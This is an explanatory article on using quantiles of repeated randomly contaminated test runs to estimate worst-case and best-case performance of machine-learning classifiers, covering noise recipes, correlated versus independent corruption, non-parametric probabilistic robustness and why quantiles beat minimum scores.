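# Estimating worst-case and best-case performance under contaminated inputs with quantiles, and the sampling error of the estimates

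## What is estimated: performance as a distribution

Quantile estimation under contamination describes how badly and how well a trained machine-learning system may perform when its input data contain errors, such as sensor noise, wrongly entered values, typing mistakes or outliers (values far from the rest). A tester randomly corrupts a set of test inputs, measures the system's performance on them, and repeats both steps many times with fresh corruption. The scores vary between repetitions, so the tester reports two quantiles to represent worst-case and best-case performance. These could be the score with 5% of the scores at or below it and the score with 95% at or below it.

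Performance under contaminated inputs needs to be estimated because the inputs a model receives in real use differ from its test data. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, advised evaluators in the US Department of Defense to measure performance under small perturbations and corruptions of the inputs, because many successful systems had turned out to be brittle. Language models are also brittle. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the spelling, spacing or phrasing of standard test questions without changing the correct answers, and average performance fell by up to about 21%. Typos alone lowered the performance of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.5 by roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

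A loss of 2% is still a single result from one set of typos. A different set, no less likely, might have lowered the model's performance more, or not at all. People who rely on the system want to know how bad its performance may get. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) frames this as the question of how robust a model is "at least" when background noise or sensor vibration affects its inputs. Neither one test score nor an average is enough to answer that question.

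### The procedure, once through

A classifier assigns each input to a category. The tester has a trained classifier, which stays fixed throughout, and a test set of n inputs, called test items, whose correct categories are known. The tester chooses a recipe for contaminating the inputs, such as "add random noise of a given size to one input in ten". The recipe fixes the contamination level, which is the share of inputs affected, the size of the corruption, or both. Chance determines which inputs are affected and exactly how they change.

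In each round, the tester draws the contamination at random, applies it to the clean test set, runs the classifier on the result and records the accuracy, which is the share of items classified correctly. The first round gives the score S₁. The second starts again from the clean test set, because corrupting the same copy twice would raise the contamination level, and uses a new draw from the same recipe to give S₂. After R rounds there are R scores. The system, the items and the recipe are the same in every round, so the scores differ only because the random draws differ.

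The scores sorted from lowest to highest are called order statistics, written S₍₁₎ to S₍R₎, where R is the number of rounds. With R = 100, the tester reports the fifth-lowest score as the 5% quantile, because five of the hundred scores are at or below it, and the 95th-lowest as the 95% quantile. In general, the rank of the reported score is q × R, rounded up, where q is the desired share of scores at or below it.

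### Distribution function and quantile

The R scores are a sample from the performance distribution, which is the distribution of the score over all the contamination draws that the recipe could have produced. Lehmann and Paromau (2026) argue in *Beyond Point Estimates* that machine-learning metrics in general are random quantities with distributions, and that a single value is one observation.

Two functions describe the distribution. The distribution function F takes a score and returns a probability,

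F(x) = P(S ≤ x),

where S is the score of a round that the tester has yet to draw. F(0.88) is the probability that the accuracy comes out at 0.88 or lower. The quantile function Q runs the other way, from a probability to a score. For a quantile level q between 0 and 1,

Q(q) = inf{x : F(x) ≥ q},

which is the smallest score x such that at least a share q of the distribution lies at or below x. If F rises smoothly, this is simply the x at which F(x) = q. Accuracy does not behave quite so smoothly. With 1,000 test items it can be 0.866 or 0.867 but nothing in between, so F climbs in jumps and may skip the value q altogether; the longer definition still picks out one score.

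Q(q) is a fixed number for a given system, test set and recipe, but the tester never observes it. The tester computes an estimate, usually written Q̂(q), by replacing F(x) in the definition with the share of the R observed scores at or below x. For 100 rounds and q = 0.05, this again gives the fifth-lowest score. A colleague who ran another 100 rounds on the same system would get a different estimate of the same Q(0.05).

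Software packages differ slightly in how they compute a quantile from sorted scores. NIST's *PERCENTILE*, a manual page for a statistics program from the US standards institute, places the quantile at position q(R + 1) in the sorted list and interpolates between neighbours. For 100 rounds and q = 0.05, that is position 5.05, a twentieth of the way from the fifth score to the sixth. Lehmann and Paromau give the same rule and call it the default in the Python library NumPy, but NumPy's default position is 1 + q(R − 1), which is 5.95 here. The discrepancy is small with 100 rounds, but a tester who compares two systems should use the same rule for both.

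### Which side is the bad one

Higher accuracy is better, so the worst-case quantile of an accuracy is a low one, such as the 5% quantile, and the best-case quantile is a high one. For a loss, a measure of error that should be as small as possible, the worst-case quantile is high and the best-case quantile is low. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) therefore measures robustness to noise with the 95% quantile of the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The two conventions are equivalent. If the error rate is 1 minus the accuracy, then a 5% quantile of 0.867 for the accuracy is a 95% quantile of 0.133 for the error rate. But readers can't tell whether "the 95% quantile" is the worst case or the best case unless the metric is named.

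"Worst-case" is also a loose term. A worst-case quantile marks where the bad tail of the distribution begins, so worse scores remain possible. *Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo with Noisy Likelihoods* (2020) examines the 90% quantile of an error measure over repeated runs and calls this a "worse-case" analysis, a more exact term, since about one run in ten should turn out worse still.

### A running example

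Suppose that a classifier's accuracy over rounds follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.02. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. A normal distribution has 5% of its probability below the point 1.645 standard deviations under the mean, and 5% above the point equally far over it. Hence

Q(0.05) = 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.867,
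Q(0.95) = 0.90 + 1.645 × 0.02 ≈ 0.933.

If the tester draws one more round by the same recipe, there is a 5% chance that its accuracy will be 0.867 (the worst-case quantile) or lower, and a 95% chance that it will be 0.933 (the best-case quantile) or lower. About one round in twenty therefore scores above 0.933, and nine in ten fall between the two values.

One round in twenty scores below 0.867, and the quantile doesn't show how far below. The 5% is a share of rounds, not of inputs. In a round that scores exactly 0.867, the classifier gets 13.3% of the items wrong. Both values are true quantiles, calculated from the assumed curve. A tester who didn't know the curve and estimated the lower quantile from 100 rounds might well get 0.863 or 0.871.

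The bell curve is a convenient approximation. It extends past the maximum possible accuracy of 1, but 1.00 is five standard deviations above the mean here, so the probability of exceeding it is below one in a million. Asymmetry would matter more, because the two quantiles would no longer be equally far from the mean. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) warns that performance distributions can be skewed or heavy-tailed (with more extreme scores than a bell curve would have), and that single values or averages of a few runs then mislead about which model is better. The procedure does not require a bell curve, since sorting works for a distribution of any shape.

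### Similar distributions that answer other questions

Several research groups report quantiles of performance while varying something other than the contamination. Lehmann and Paromau train the same kind of model hundreds of times from different random starting conditions. Their results are a good argument for looking at quantiles. For one image classifier, two sources of variation in training gave nearly equal mean accuracies, 0.874 and 0.872. The interval for the 10% quantile was 0.870 to 0.873 for one source and 0.860 to 0.868 for the other, so the bad runs were clearly worse with the second. But each score in such a distribution comes from a different trained model. Someone who already has one of those models and wants to know how noise will affect it needs a distribution over noise.

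*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the present case. It keeps a language model fixed, varies the prompt template (the wording in which a test question reaches the model), and defines F and Q over the scores of the different templates. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 5% quantile as the performance that a user without skill in prompting may end up with, and the 95% quantile as what an expert could achieve. The upper quantile can't be interpreted this way under contamination, because nobody picks the noise as an expert picks a template. It describes a lucky draw, not an attainable target. Maia Polo and colleagues also work with a given list of templates, so with enough computing they could score every one and know the distribution exactly. Random noise has no such list, so the distribution of scores has to be estimated by sampling.

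Probabilistic robustness is a similar quantity, but it concerns individual inputs and does not determine how much the score of a whole test set varies between rounds. As *PRBench* (2025) describes it, the tester makes many noisy copies of each input that the model classifies correctly when clean, computes the share of copies still classified correctly, and averages these shares over the inputs. Suppose a classifier gets each of 10,000 items right with probability 0.90 under noise, so the average per-input robustness is 0.90 whether or not the items' errors are independent. If the noise affects each item independently, the random variation largely averages out within a round, and the accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 0.003 and a 5% quantile of about 0.895. If a whole round shares the same bad conditions, such as one misaligned camera for all the images, the items fail together.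 The standard deviation can then be 0.02, as in the running example, and the 5% quantile 0.867.

### Three meanings of "contamination"

Here, contamination means random corruption of the inputs that a finished system receives at test time. This corruption changes the system's score but not the system itself. The term has two other established uses in this field, and the three are easy to confuse because they all concern problems with data.

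In statistics, "contamination" more often refers to the data used to fit a model. The standard description goes back to Peter Huber's 1964 work. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) states it as a mixture, (1 − ε)P + εQ, in which a share ε of the observations comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution Q (not the quantile function) and the rest from the distribution P of interest. Corrupted training data change the system itself. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026), for example, bounds how sensitive a fitted predictor is to the replacement of several training observations. Deliberate corruption is usually called poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Training and test data can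 both be contaminated, and *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) sets the level for each separately in its simulations, at 10%, 25% or 50%.

In language model evaluation, a benchmark (a public test set) is called contaminated when its questions appear in a model's training data, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) classes as a form of leakage. No input is corrupt, and the score tends to go up because the model can recall answers instead of working them out. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, together with their reference solutions. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.17 to 68.55.

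If a model has memorised clean questions that leaked into its training data, its score on them is inflated, and corrupting the questions may disrupt its recall as well as its ability to do the task. A steep drop in score could then come from fragility, memorisation or both, and the quantiles alone would not separate them.

### Rounds and test items

The procedure involves two sample sizes, the number of rounds R and the number of test items n. A test with 100 rounds on 1,000 items takes 100,000 predictions but yields only 100 scores from which to estimate a quantile. Lehmann and Paromau use n for the number of repetitions, which is R here, and explicitly warn against confusing it with the volume of data.

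The number of rounds and the number of test items control different errors. More rounds bring the estimate Q̂(q) closer to the true quantile Q(q) for a given test set, but they don't show whether that test set represents the inputs the system will meet later. Brown and colleagues point out that two test sets from the same source would not give identical performance even if the evaluator knew the source perfectly. A tester could run a million rounds on 50 items and know the 5% quantile for those items almost exactly, but the quantile for another 50 items might be several points higher or lower.

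## How a round of contamination is drawn

The tester has to specify the random draw in detail for the quantiles to be meaningful, because "corrupt 10% of the data" is ambiguous. It could mean corrupting one record in ten or one value in ten. The corrupted values could be slightly wrong or absurd, and the records could go wrong for unrelated reasons or because of one faulty device. These readings can produce the same average accuracy and still differ by 20 percentage points in the 5% quantile.

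### Adding noise to numeric features

Test data often form a table with one row per item and one column per feature, such as age or income. A simple way to corrupt the numbers is to add random noise:

x̃ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + b σⱼ εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for item i, σⱼ is the standard deviation of that feature, εᵢⱼ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and b sets the size of the corruption. The factor σⱼ scales the error to each feature, because an error of 5 is large for an age but negligible for an annual income. Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, call b the budget. With b = 0.02, 99.7% of the corrupted values lie within 0.06 standard deviations of the original.

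The errors in different features can be independent or correlated. Prakash and colleagues favour errors with the same correlations as the data, so that two features that normally rise together tend to be wrong in the same direction. They compared both versions on records of credit card customers in Taiwan, with b = 0.05, and measured how far the predictions of three models moved. For a model built from many small decision trees, the measure was 0.521 with correlated noise and 0.456 with independent noise. Several features in these records carry much the same information, so errors that push them all one way change the prediction more than errors that partly cancel. The scale of the noise had a much larger effect. When Prakash and colleagues adapted it to each feature's local spread, with smaller errors where many values lie close together, the measure fell from 0.521 to 0.159.

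Whole-number features need rounding after the noise is added, and rounding can remove the contamination. A value changes only if the noise is at least 0.5 in either direction. For a count with a standard deviation of 2 and b = 0.05, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the probability of a change is below one in a million. Prakash and colleagues raised the noise scale for such features by hand.

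Additive noise suits faults that leave the recorded value near the true one, such as the jitter of a measuring instrument. It is as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so it does not represent an instrument that always reads high. Scaling the noise by σⱼ is a convenience, since a thermometer's error depends on the thermometer and not on how much temperature varies among the patients in the test set. A tester who knows the instrument's actual error should use that instead.

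### Replacing values

A sensor stuck at zero, or a code such as 999 typed in place of an age, reveals nothing about the true value. For faults of this kind the tester replaces the value: with probability 1 − ε the original stays, and with probability ε a draw from another distribution takes its place. The corrupted inputs then follow Huber's mixture,

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

with clean inputs from P and replacements from Q. Statisticians who fit models to contaminated data assume nothing about Q, as Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, explain, because they want to learn about P in spite of the outliers. A tester who simulates contamination can't leave Q open, since a computer can only draw from a distribution that somebody has specified. Q could be a constant such as 0, a wide range of implausible values, or the values that other items have for the same feature.

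The share ε is ambiguous too. In casewise contamination, ε is the probability that a whole item goes bad, with all its features. In cellwise contamination, each single value has probability ε of going bad, independently of the others. An item with d features then contains at least one wrong value with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

Hubert and colleagues calculate that corrupting each value independently with probability ε = 0.05 puts at least one error in 51% of items with 14 features and in 97% of items with 70. *Robust estimation of precision matrices under cellwise contamination* (2015) reports that only 4% of items with 30 features stay clean at ε = 0.1. A tester who has 14 features and wants one item in ten to contain an error should therefore corrupt only about 0.75% of the values.

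Real faults often fall between the two extremes. If one instrument supplies five of the features, its failure corrupts those five and leaves the rest intact. *Cellwise, Blockwise, and Casewise Robust Multiblock PCA for Sustainable and Inclusive Wellbeing* (2026) introduces a separate model for this case, called blockwise contamination, in which several values of an item are corrupted together.

### Categorical features

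Categories such as gender or type of weather have no natural scale, so adding noise to them makes no sense. Levene and Harris leave them unchanged because, they argue, a different gender would completely alter the meaning of the record. Prakash and colleagues also advise caution. If a recipe changes the season from summer to winter but leaves the temperature at 30 degrees, the model receives an input that would hardly ever occur in practice.

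Testers who still need to corrupt categories can use one of two methods. The simpler one, shuffling, draws a new category at random according to how common each one is. It ignores the size of a change, although a change from "foggy" to "rainy" is intuitively smaller than one from "foggy" to "sunny". The second method therefore measures the distance between two categories as the difference between the average outcomes of their items, rescaled so that the two most dissimilar categories of a feature are at distance 1. For each item, the tester adds up the distances over all categorical features and draws a new combination from those that occur in the training data and lie within a total distance of b × p, where b is the budget and p is the number of features.

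This limit can exempt a feature from contamination without anyone noticing. In their credit card test, Prakash and colleagues used three categorical features and a budget of 0.2, which gives a limit of 0.6 if the features have equal weight. The two categories of a yes-or-no feature are always a distance of 1 apart, so such a feature never changes at that budget.

The right choice depends on why the tester is corrupting the inputs. Small, plausible changes work well for testing whether a model's predictions are stable. But someone who clicks the wrong menu entry doesn't pick a similar category, and the resulting record may well be absurd. For simulating such errors, shuffling is more realistic than the distance-based method, and leaving the categories unchanged assumes that they are always correct.

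### Independent draws average out

The recipe must also specify whether contamination affects the items in a round independently or together. Suppose a classifier answers 950 of 1,000 clean items correctly. In each round, each item is contaminated independently with probability 0.1. Contamination makes a correct answer wrong half the time and leaves wrong answers wrong.

Each of the 950 items then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of becoming wrong. Because the items are independent, the number that become wrong follows a binomial distribution, with mean 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 and variance 950 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 45.1. The standard deviation is about 6.7 items. The accuracy therefore has mean 0.9025 and standard deviation 0.0067, and its 5% quantile is about 0.891.

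Now take 100,000 items of the same kind. The mean stays at 0.9025, but the standard deviation drops to 0.0007. In general it is

√(a f (1 − f) / n),

where a is the clean accuracy (0.95), f is the probability that a correct answer turns wrong (0.05) and n is the number of items. A hundred times as many items make the spread ten times smaller. The 5% quantile is now 0.901, almost the same as the mean. The "worst case" has improved by a full percentage point although the classifier and the contamination are unchanged, and an evaluator could improve it further just by adding test items.

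If the tester corrupts exactly 100 of the 1,000 items in each round, instead of giving each item a 10% chance of corruption, the amount of contamination no longer varies between rounds. The standard deviation falls from 0.0067 to 0.0050, and the mean stays the same.

Averaging works for accuracy because one item can change the score by at most 1/n, however extreme its values are. A squared error has no such limit. *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* simulates test data in which 5% of the errors come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The simulation contaminates the true answers rather than the inputs, but it illustrates the problem with averaging an unbounded loss. The expected loss does not exist, and the average test loss does not converge as the test set grows.

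### One draw for the whole round

Suppose instead that each round has a severity Z that applies to all items, such as the amount of dirt on a lens. The variance of the score S then splits into two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | Z)] + Var(E[S | Z]).

The first part is the chance variation between items at a given severity, averaged over severities. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second part is the variation in expected score across severities, and it does not depend on n.

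In the same example, suppose the probability that contamination hits an item varies between rounds, uniformly from 0 to 0.2. The average probability is still 0.1, so the mean accuracy is still 0.9025, but accuracy now ranges from about 0.95 in the best rounds to about 0.855 in the worst. The standard deviation of accuracy across rounds barely falls with more items, from 0.028 with 1,000 to 0.027 with 100,000.

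In one intermediate case, items come in batches of 100 and contamination affects whole batches. The spread still shrinks, but it depends on the number of batches, not the number of items. The table compares five schemes under the assumptions of the example. All five have a mean accuracy of 0.9025.

| How contamination hits the items | Standard deviation, 1,000 items | Standard deviation, 100,000 items | 5% quantile, 1,000 items | 5% quantile, 100,000 items |
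|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one item in ten | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.894 | 0.902 |
| Each item independently, probability 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| Whole batches of 100, probability 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 0.811 | 0.895 |
| One probability per round, uniform from 0 to 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| One probability per round: 0.05 in nine rounds out of ten, 0.55 in the tenth | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

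The last scheme describes a device that usually works well and sometimes fails badly. A tester who knows only that one item in ten is corrupt on average can't tell whether the 5% quantile is 0.90 or 0.69.

The classifier in the running example has mean accuracy 0.90 and standard deviation 0.02. If the items are independent, the standard deviation is at most √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which reaches 0.02 only if the test set has no more than 225 items. With a larger test set, the errors on different items must be positively correlated. If every item has the same accuracy of 0.90, an average correlation of 0.0044 between the errors of two items is enough to keep the standard deviation at 0.02, however large the test set is. A tester would hardly notice such a small correlation by looking at pairs of items.

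Papers do not always make clear which version they use. Levene and Harris, for instance, define their error measure with a single noise term added to every input, but in their experiments on real data they draw a separate error for each value.

### Matching the draw to the fault

Independent draws suit errors with separate causes, such as typing mistakes in records that many people entered. The 5% quantile then reflects bad luck in the number and location of errors. This quantile depends on n, so n should be the number of items over which the user cares about performance. If a clinic processes 1,000 records a day and wants to know about a bad day, a round should contain 1,000 records. For the total over a year, the quantile will correctly be close to the mean.

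All readings from a degraded sensor pass through the same worn part, so the tester should use a shared draw, with one severity per round applied to the same features of every item. If a round stands for one sensor, one sensor in twenty has an accuracy at or below the 5% quantile, so an operator with 500 sensors can expect about 25 of them in that range. Independent draws would not reveal these sensors, because they spread the same amount of corruption evenly over all devices. When a test set mixes readings from many sensors, the tester should draw one severity for each sensor, which is the batch scheme in the table.

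Some faults depend on the input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* gives the example of image noise that is stronger in dark regions, and contrasts it with constant vibration or temperature drift, which affects all images from a camera equally. Whether noise depends on the input is separate from whether the items share a draw, because two images can receive different noise from the same distribution.

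Research on errors in tables distinguishes three mechanisms: errors that occur completely at random, errors that are more likely for certain values of other features, and errors that are more likely for certain values of the affected feature itself, such as high incomes. All the recipes above assume the first. If errors are concentrated in the items that are hardest for the classifier, these recipes give the wrong mean as well as the wrong quantiles. *MechDetect* (2025) presents an algorithm that identified the correct mechanism with a mean accuracy of 89%, but it needs clean data and a record of which values are wrong. A tester would have to audit a sample of real records to obtain both. *CURED* (2026) demonstrates software for the opposite task, generating errors in tables from realistic error models.

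Shared draws require the tester to assume a distribution for the severity, and with large test sets that assumption almost completely determines the quantile. Maintenance logs or past failures may provide the distribution. Without them, 0.860 and 0.689 in the table are equally defensible, and a tester should report the assumed distribution with the result.

### Does the shape of the noise matter?

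The normal distribution is the usual choice for additive noise, mostly out of habit. The choice may matter little for inputs with many features. A linear classifier compares weighted sums of the features, so noise affects its decision only through a weighted sum of the errors. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, show that this sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of features grows, whatever the distribution of the individual errors, as long as the errors are independent and no small group of them dominates the sum. This is the central limit theorem applied to the features of one input. Neural networks are not linear, but Han and colleagues approximate them by linear functions near each input.

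So an image classifier with thousands of pixels should respond similarly to normal and uniform noise of the same variance. The argument fails for a table with ten columns, for a model that relies mainly on one feature, and for errors that are correlated across features.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* includes tests of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Of the images that the model classified correctly when clean, it still classified 95.3% correctly under normal noise, 97.2% under uniform noise and 95.1% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. All three draw each pixel's error independently. When an algorithm chose the distribution and could correlate the errors across pixels, the figure dropped to 76.3%.

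### When the noise distribution is unknown

That last figure is an estimate of non-parametric probabilistic robustness, which replaces an assumed noise distribution with the most damaging one in a permitted set. For an input x with correct class y, a classifier h and noise η from a distribution ω, ordinary probabilistic robustness is the probability of a correct answer,

PR(x, y, ω) = P(h(x + η) = y).

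The non-parametric version takes the smallest such probability,

NPPR(x, y) = inf PR(x, y, ω) over all ω in 𝒫,

and averages it over the inputs. The set 𝒫 contains the admissible distributions, none of which may produce noise beyond a fixed limit. In the main experiments no pixel may change by more than 16 of its 255 brightness steps.

NPPR is never higher than the ordinary value for any distribution in 𝒫, and never lower than adversarial robustness, the share of inputs that withstand every perturbation within the limit. If 𝒫 contains every distribution within the limit, NPPR equals adversarial robustness, because the most damaging distribution then puts all its probability on a single harmful perturbation. How informative NPPR is therefore depends on how 𝒫 is restricted, so the tester still has to decide which noise is possible.

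In practice, the researchers search a smaller family, mixtures of K normal distributions:

1. A small neural network outputs the weights, means and covariances of the mixture. Depending on the version, these are the same for all images or vary with the image, its class or both.
2. The algorithm draws low-resolution noise from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and squeezes it into the permitted range.
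3. It adjusts the small network over 50 passes through the training images so that the noise pushes the classifier, which stays fixed, towards wrong answers.
4. It then draws fresh noise for the test images and counts the correct answers.

Across three image collections and four types of classifier, NPPR always lay between the other two measures. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, NPPR was 76.3%, while a deliberate search for harmful perturbations left only 3.1% of the images correctly classified. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, NPPR was 53.2%, compared with 92.3% under normal noise. The gap between NPPR and accuracy under random noise narrows when the noise is weak. With a limit of 4 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, NPPR was 96.8% and accuracy under uniform noise was 99.7%.

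The estimates are less conservative than the definition requires, because a search can stop short of the minimum. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* acknowledges this for the choice of K, where one version of the estimate fell from 78.6% to 76.3% to 73.1% as K rose from 3 to 7 to 12. Its results suggest a larger shortfall. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that is the same for all images as a special case, so its minimum can't be higher. Yet with K = 7 the estimate was 84.2% for image-dependent noise and 73.3% for image-independent noise, so the search must have missed the minimum by a wide margin in the first case. When the researchers optimised noise directly at full resolution, one version of the estimate was 36.9%. They left this variant out of the main experiments because it was unstable and computationally demanding. If such noise counts as admissible, though,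 the true value is at most 36.9%.

Performance can also fall below even a low value under faults outside 𝒫. Blur, for example, can change a pixel by more than a per-pixel limit allows. Mild motion blur reduced ResNet18 to 73.7% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and to 33.8% on Tiny ImageNet, below the NPPR estimates of 76.3% and 53.2%.

NPPR, like ordinary probabilistic robustness, is not a quantile over rounds and can give a very different result. Over ten runs, the 76.3% figure had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, as expected when thousands of images receive independent noise. The 5% quantile of those runs would have been about 76.2%, and more rounds with the same noise would not have revealed the 20-point difference between distributions. A tester can also take the worst case across distributions when using quantiles, by running the whole procedure under several plausible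 recipes and reporting the lowest 5% quantile. For the five recipes in the table, that would be 0.689.

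## Why quantiles are used instead of the lowest and highest scores

The lowest of the R scores tends to fall and the highest tends to rise as the tester adds rounds. If the tester reported them as the worst and best cases, the results would depend on the number of rounds as well as on the system. However, both scores actually occurred, and reporting them doesn't require choosing a quantile level.

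### The lowest score depends on the number of rounds

In the running example, the true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.867 and 0.933 however many rounds the tester runs. The extremes behave differently.

| Rounds | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score | Chance that one more round is lower still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 1 in 21 |
| 100 | 0.850 | 0.950 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.835 | 0.965 | 1 in 1,001 |
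| 10,000 | 0.823 | 0.977 | 1 in 10,001 |

The last column holds for any performance distribution without ties. Each of R + 1 rounds is equally likely to score lowest, so the final one scores below all the others with probability 1/(R + 1). The lowest of 100 scores is therefore a rough estimate of the 1% quantile, and the lowest of 1,000 roughly estimates the 0.1% quantile. A tester who uses the minimum is still estimating a quantile, but its level depends on how many rounds the budget allows.

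Suppose one evaluator runs 100 rounds and another runs 10,000. They test the same classifier with the same recipe and report worst cases of about 0.850 and 0.823. The larger test has a 99% chance of giving the lower minimum, because the lowest of all 10,100 scores is equally likely to come from any round. If the second evaluator instead tested a classifier that was one percentage point more accurate in every round, its expected minimum would be 0.833, so it would still look worse than the first. A developer can therefore expect to report a better worst case by running fewer rounds.

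As R grows, the lowest score approaches the lowest score that the recipe can produce, but that limit is rarely informative. In the earlier example, the classifier answers 950 of 1,000 clean items correctly. If each correct answer has an independent 5% chance of turning wrong, all 950 could turn wrong in one round, so the limit is an accuracy of 0. The probability of such a round is 0.05⁹⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹²³⁶.

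How fast the lowest score falls as rounds are added depends on the shape of the distribution's lower tail. With 100,000 items and one contamination probability per round, drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, the expected lowest accuracy drops only from about 0.856 with 100 rounds to 0.853 with 10,000. The drop is small because the tester assumed that the probability never exceeds 0.2, which gives accuracy a nearly fixed lower limit.

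The 5% quantile can differ from the lowest score only when there are more than 20 rounds, because with 20 or fewer it has rank 1 in the sorted list.

### The same choice in robust statistics

Statisticians face a similar choice when they study estimators, the procedures that compute a model's parameters from data. They want to know how far outliers in the data can push an estimate away from the true value. The maximum bias curve gives the answer for each contamination fraction ε. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024), adapting a textbook definition by Huber and Ronchetti, describes it as the worst possible bias at a given fraction. For an estimator T and a true parameter θ, it can be written as

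B(ε) = sup |T((1 − ε)P + εH) − θ|,

where P is the distribution of clean data and the supremum runs over every outlier distribution H. T is applied to whole distributions, as if the data were unlimited, so chance plays no part and B(ε) is a fixed number.

Deriving the curve is difficult, however. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) notes that only a few such curves exist for estimators of the joint spread of several variables, and therefore compares estimators by simulation as well. With simulation, the results again depend on chance. If a researcher generates contaminated data many times and takes the largest error over all runs, more runs can only increase that maximum or leave it unchanged.

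Muma and Zoubir (2016), in *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation*, replaced the largest error with a quantile. They studied time series in which each value depends on earlier ones, such as the intervals between heartbeats. Their quantile bias curve QBCα(ε) is the error that α% of the runs do not exceed when a fraction ε of the data is contaminated. QBC50 is the median error, and QBC100 is the largest error over all runs, which is the usual approximation of the maximum bias curve.

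One experiment simulated series of 10,000 values in which each value was 0.5 times the previous one plus random noise. It added outliers of size +c or −c to a share ε of the values, chosen at random, and varied c over a grid. A new method, designed to stop one outlier from affecting the calculation at several points in time, then estimated the factor 0.5 from the contaminated series. From ε = 0.38 upwards, the largest error stayed at 0.5, which means that the estimate had shrunk to zero, as if the values in the series were unrelated.

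Muma and Zoubir could see from the curves for lower α that only a minority of runs had broken down once 38% of the values were contaminated. Judged by the maximum alone, the method would have seemed useless from that point. Someone choosing a method needs to know how often it breaks down as well as whether it can, and the largest error doesn't show how often.

A high quantile can also reveal failures that a median hides. *Variational Bayesian Monte Carlo with Noisy Likelihoods* compares algorithms that fit models from noisy calculations, using 100 runs per problem. On a model of how people choose between options while looking at them, one of the older algorithms had a reasonably good median error but a much higher 90% quantile. Only about half its runs went well enough, so a user who ran it once could not rely on the result.

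In both studies, the noise or outliers are in the data an algorithm learns from, whereas here they are in the inputs to a finished system. The argument for quantiles still applies because it concerns only how to summarise many random runs.

### What the best-case quantile adds

Nobody needs protection from a lucky draw, so a high quantile of accuracy is useful mainly in combination with the low one. The difference between them,

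W = Q(0.95) − Q(0.05),

is 0.066 in the running example, and it measures how sensitive the score is to the particular draw of contamination. The distance between the lowest and highest scores can't serve this purpose, because it grows from 0.100 with 100 rounds to 0.154 with 10,000.

Suppose a second classifier also has a 5% quantile of 0.867, but a 95% quantile of only 0.875. In 90% of rounds, its score falls within a range of less than one percentage point. The first classifier usually does better and the second is more predictable, but a reader who saw only the low quantile would think they were equivalent.

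Reporting the median alongside the 5% and 95% quantiles shows whether the distribution is lopsided. The device from the previous section contaminates 5% of the items in nine rounds out of ten and 55% in the tenth. With 100,000 items, its median accuracy is 0.926, which is about 0.1 percentage points below the 95% quantile but 24 points above the 5% quantile. A user can conclude that the device usually performs close to its best and occasionally fails badly.

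The width is a poor measure of robustness by itself. In *Measuring Robustness for NLP*, Yu, Khan and Xu (2022) define robustness as consistency of performance and accept that a system with consistently terrible performance therefore counts as robust. Width also misses any loss that occurs in every round. If independent contamination lowers the accuracy on a very large test set from 0.95 to 0.90, the drop is almost the same in every round, so the width is close to zero.

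Comparing the quantile with the clean score shows that loss. Levene and Harris divide the 95% quantile of the error under noise by the error on clean inputs. For a network that classifies breast tumours, their fitted curve for this ratio reached 2 when the noise in every feature was about 0.3 of that feature's standard deviation.

The best-case quantile also helps readers detect selective reporting. A developer who runs 100 rounds and publishes only the best can expect to report about 0.950. If an independent tester estimates the 95% quantile at 0.933, readers can see that the published score is better than at least 19 rounds in 20. A single round has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 0.950. Milder selection is harder to detect, because the best of 10 rounds averages about 0.931 and exceeds the 95% quantile only 40% of the time.

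### Averaging the scores beyond the quantile

Expected shortfall, which researchers also call conditional value-at-risk, takes account of how bad the scores beyond the quantile are. It is the mean of the scores in that tail. For an accuracy and a level q,

ES(q) = (1/q) ∫₀^q Q(u) du,

which averages all the quantiles from the lowest up to Q(q). In the running example, ES(0.05) is 0.859, compared with a 5% quantile of 0.867. Like the quantile, and unlike the minimum, it is a fixed number that does not depend on R.

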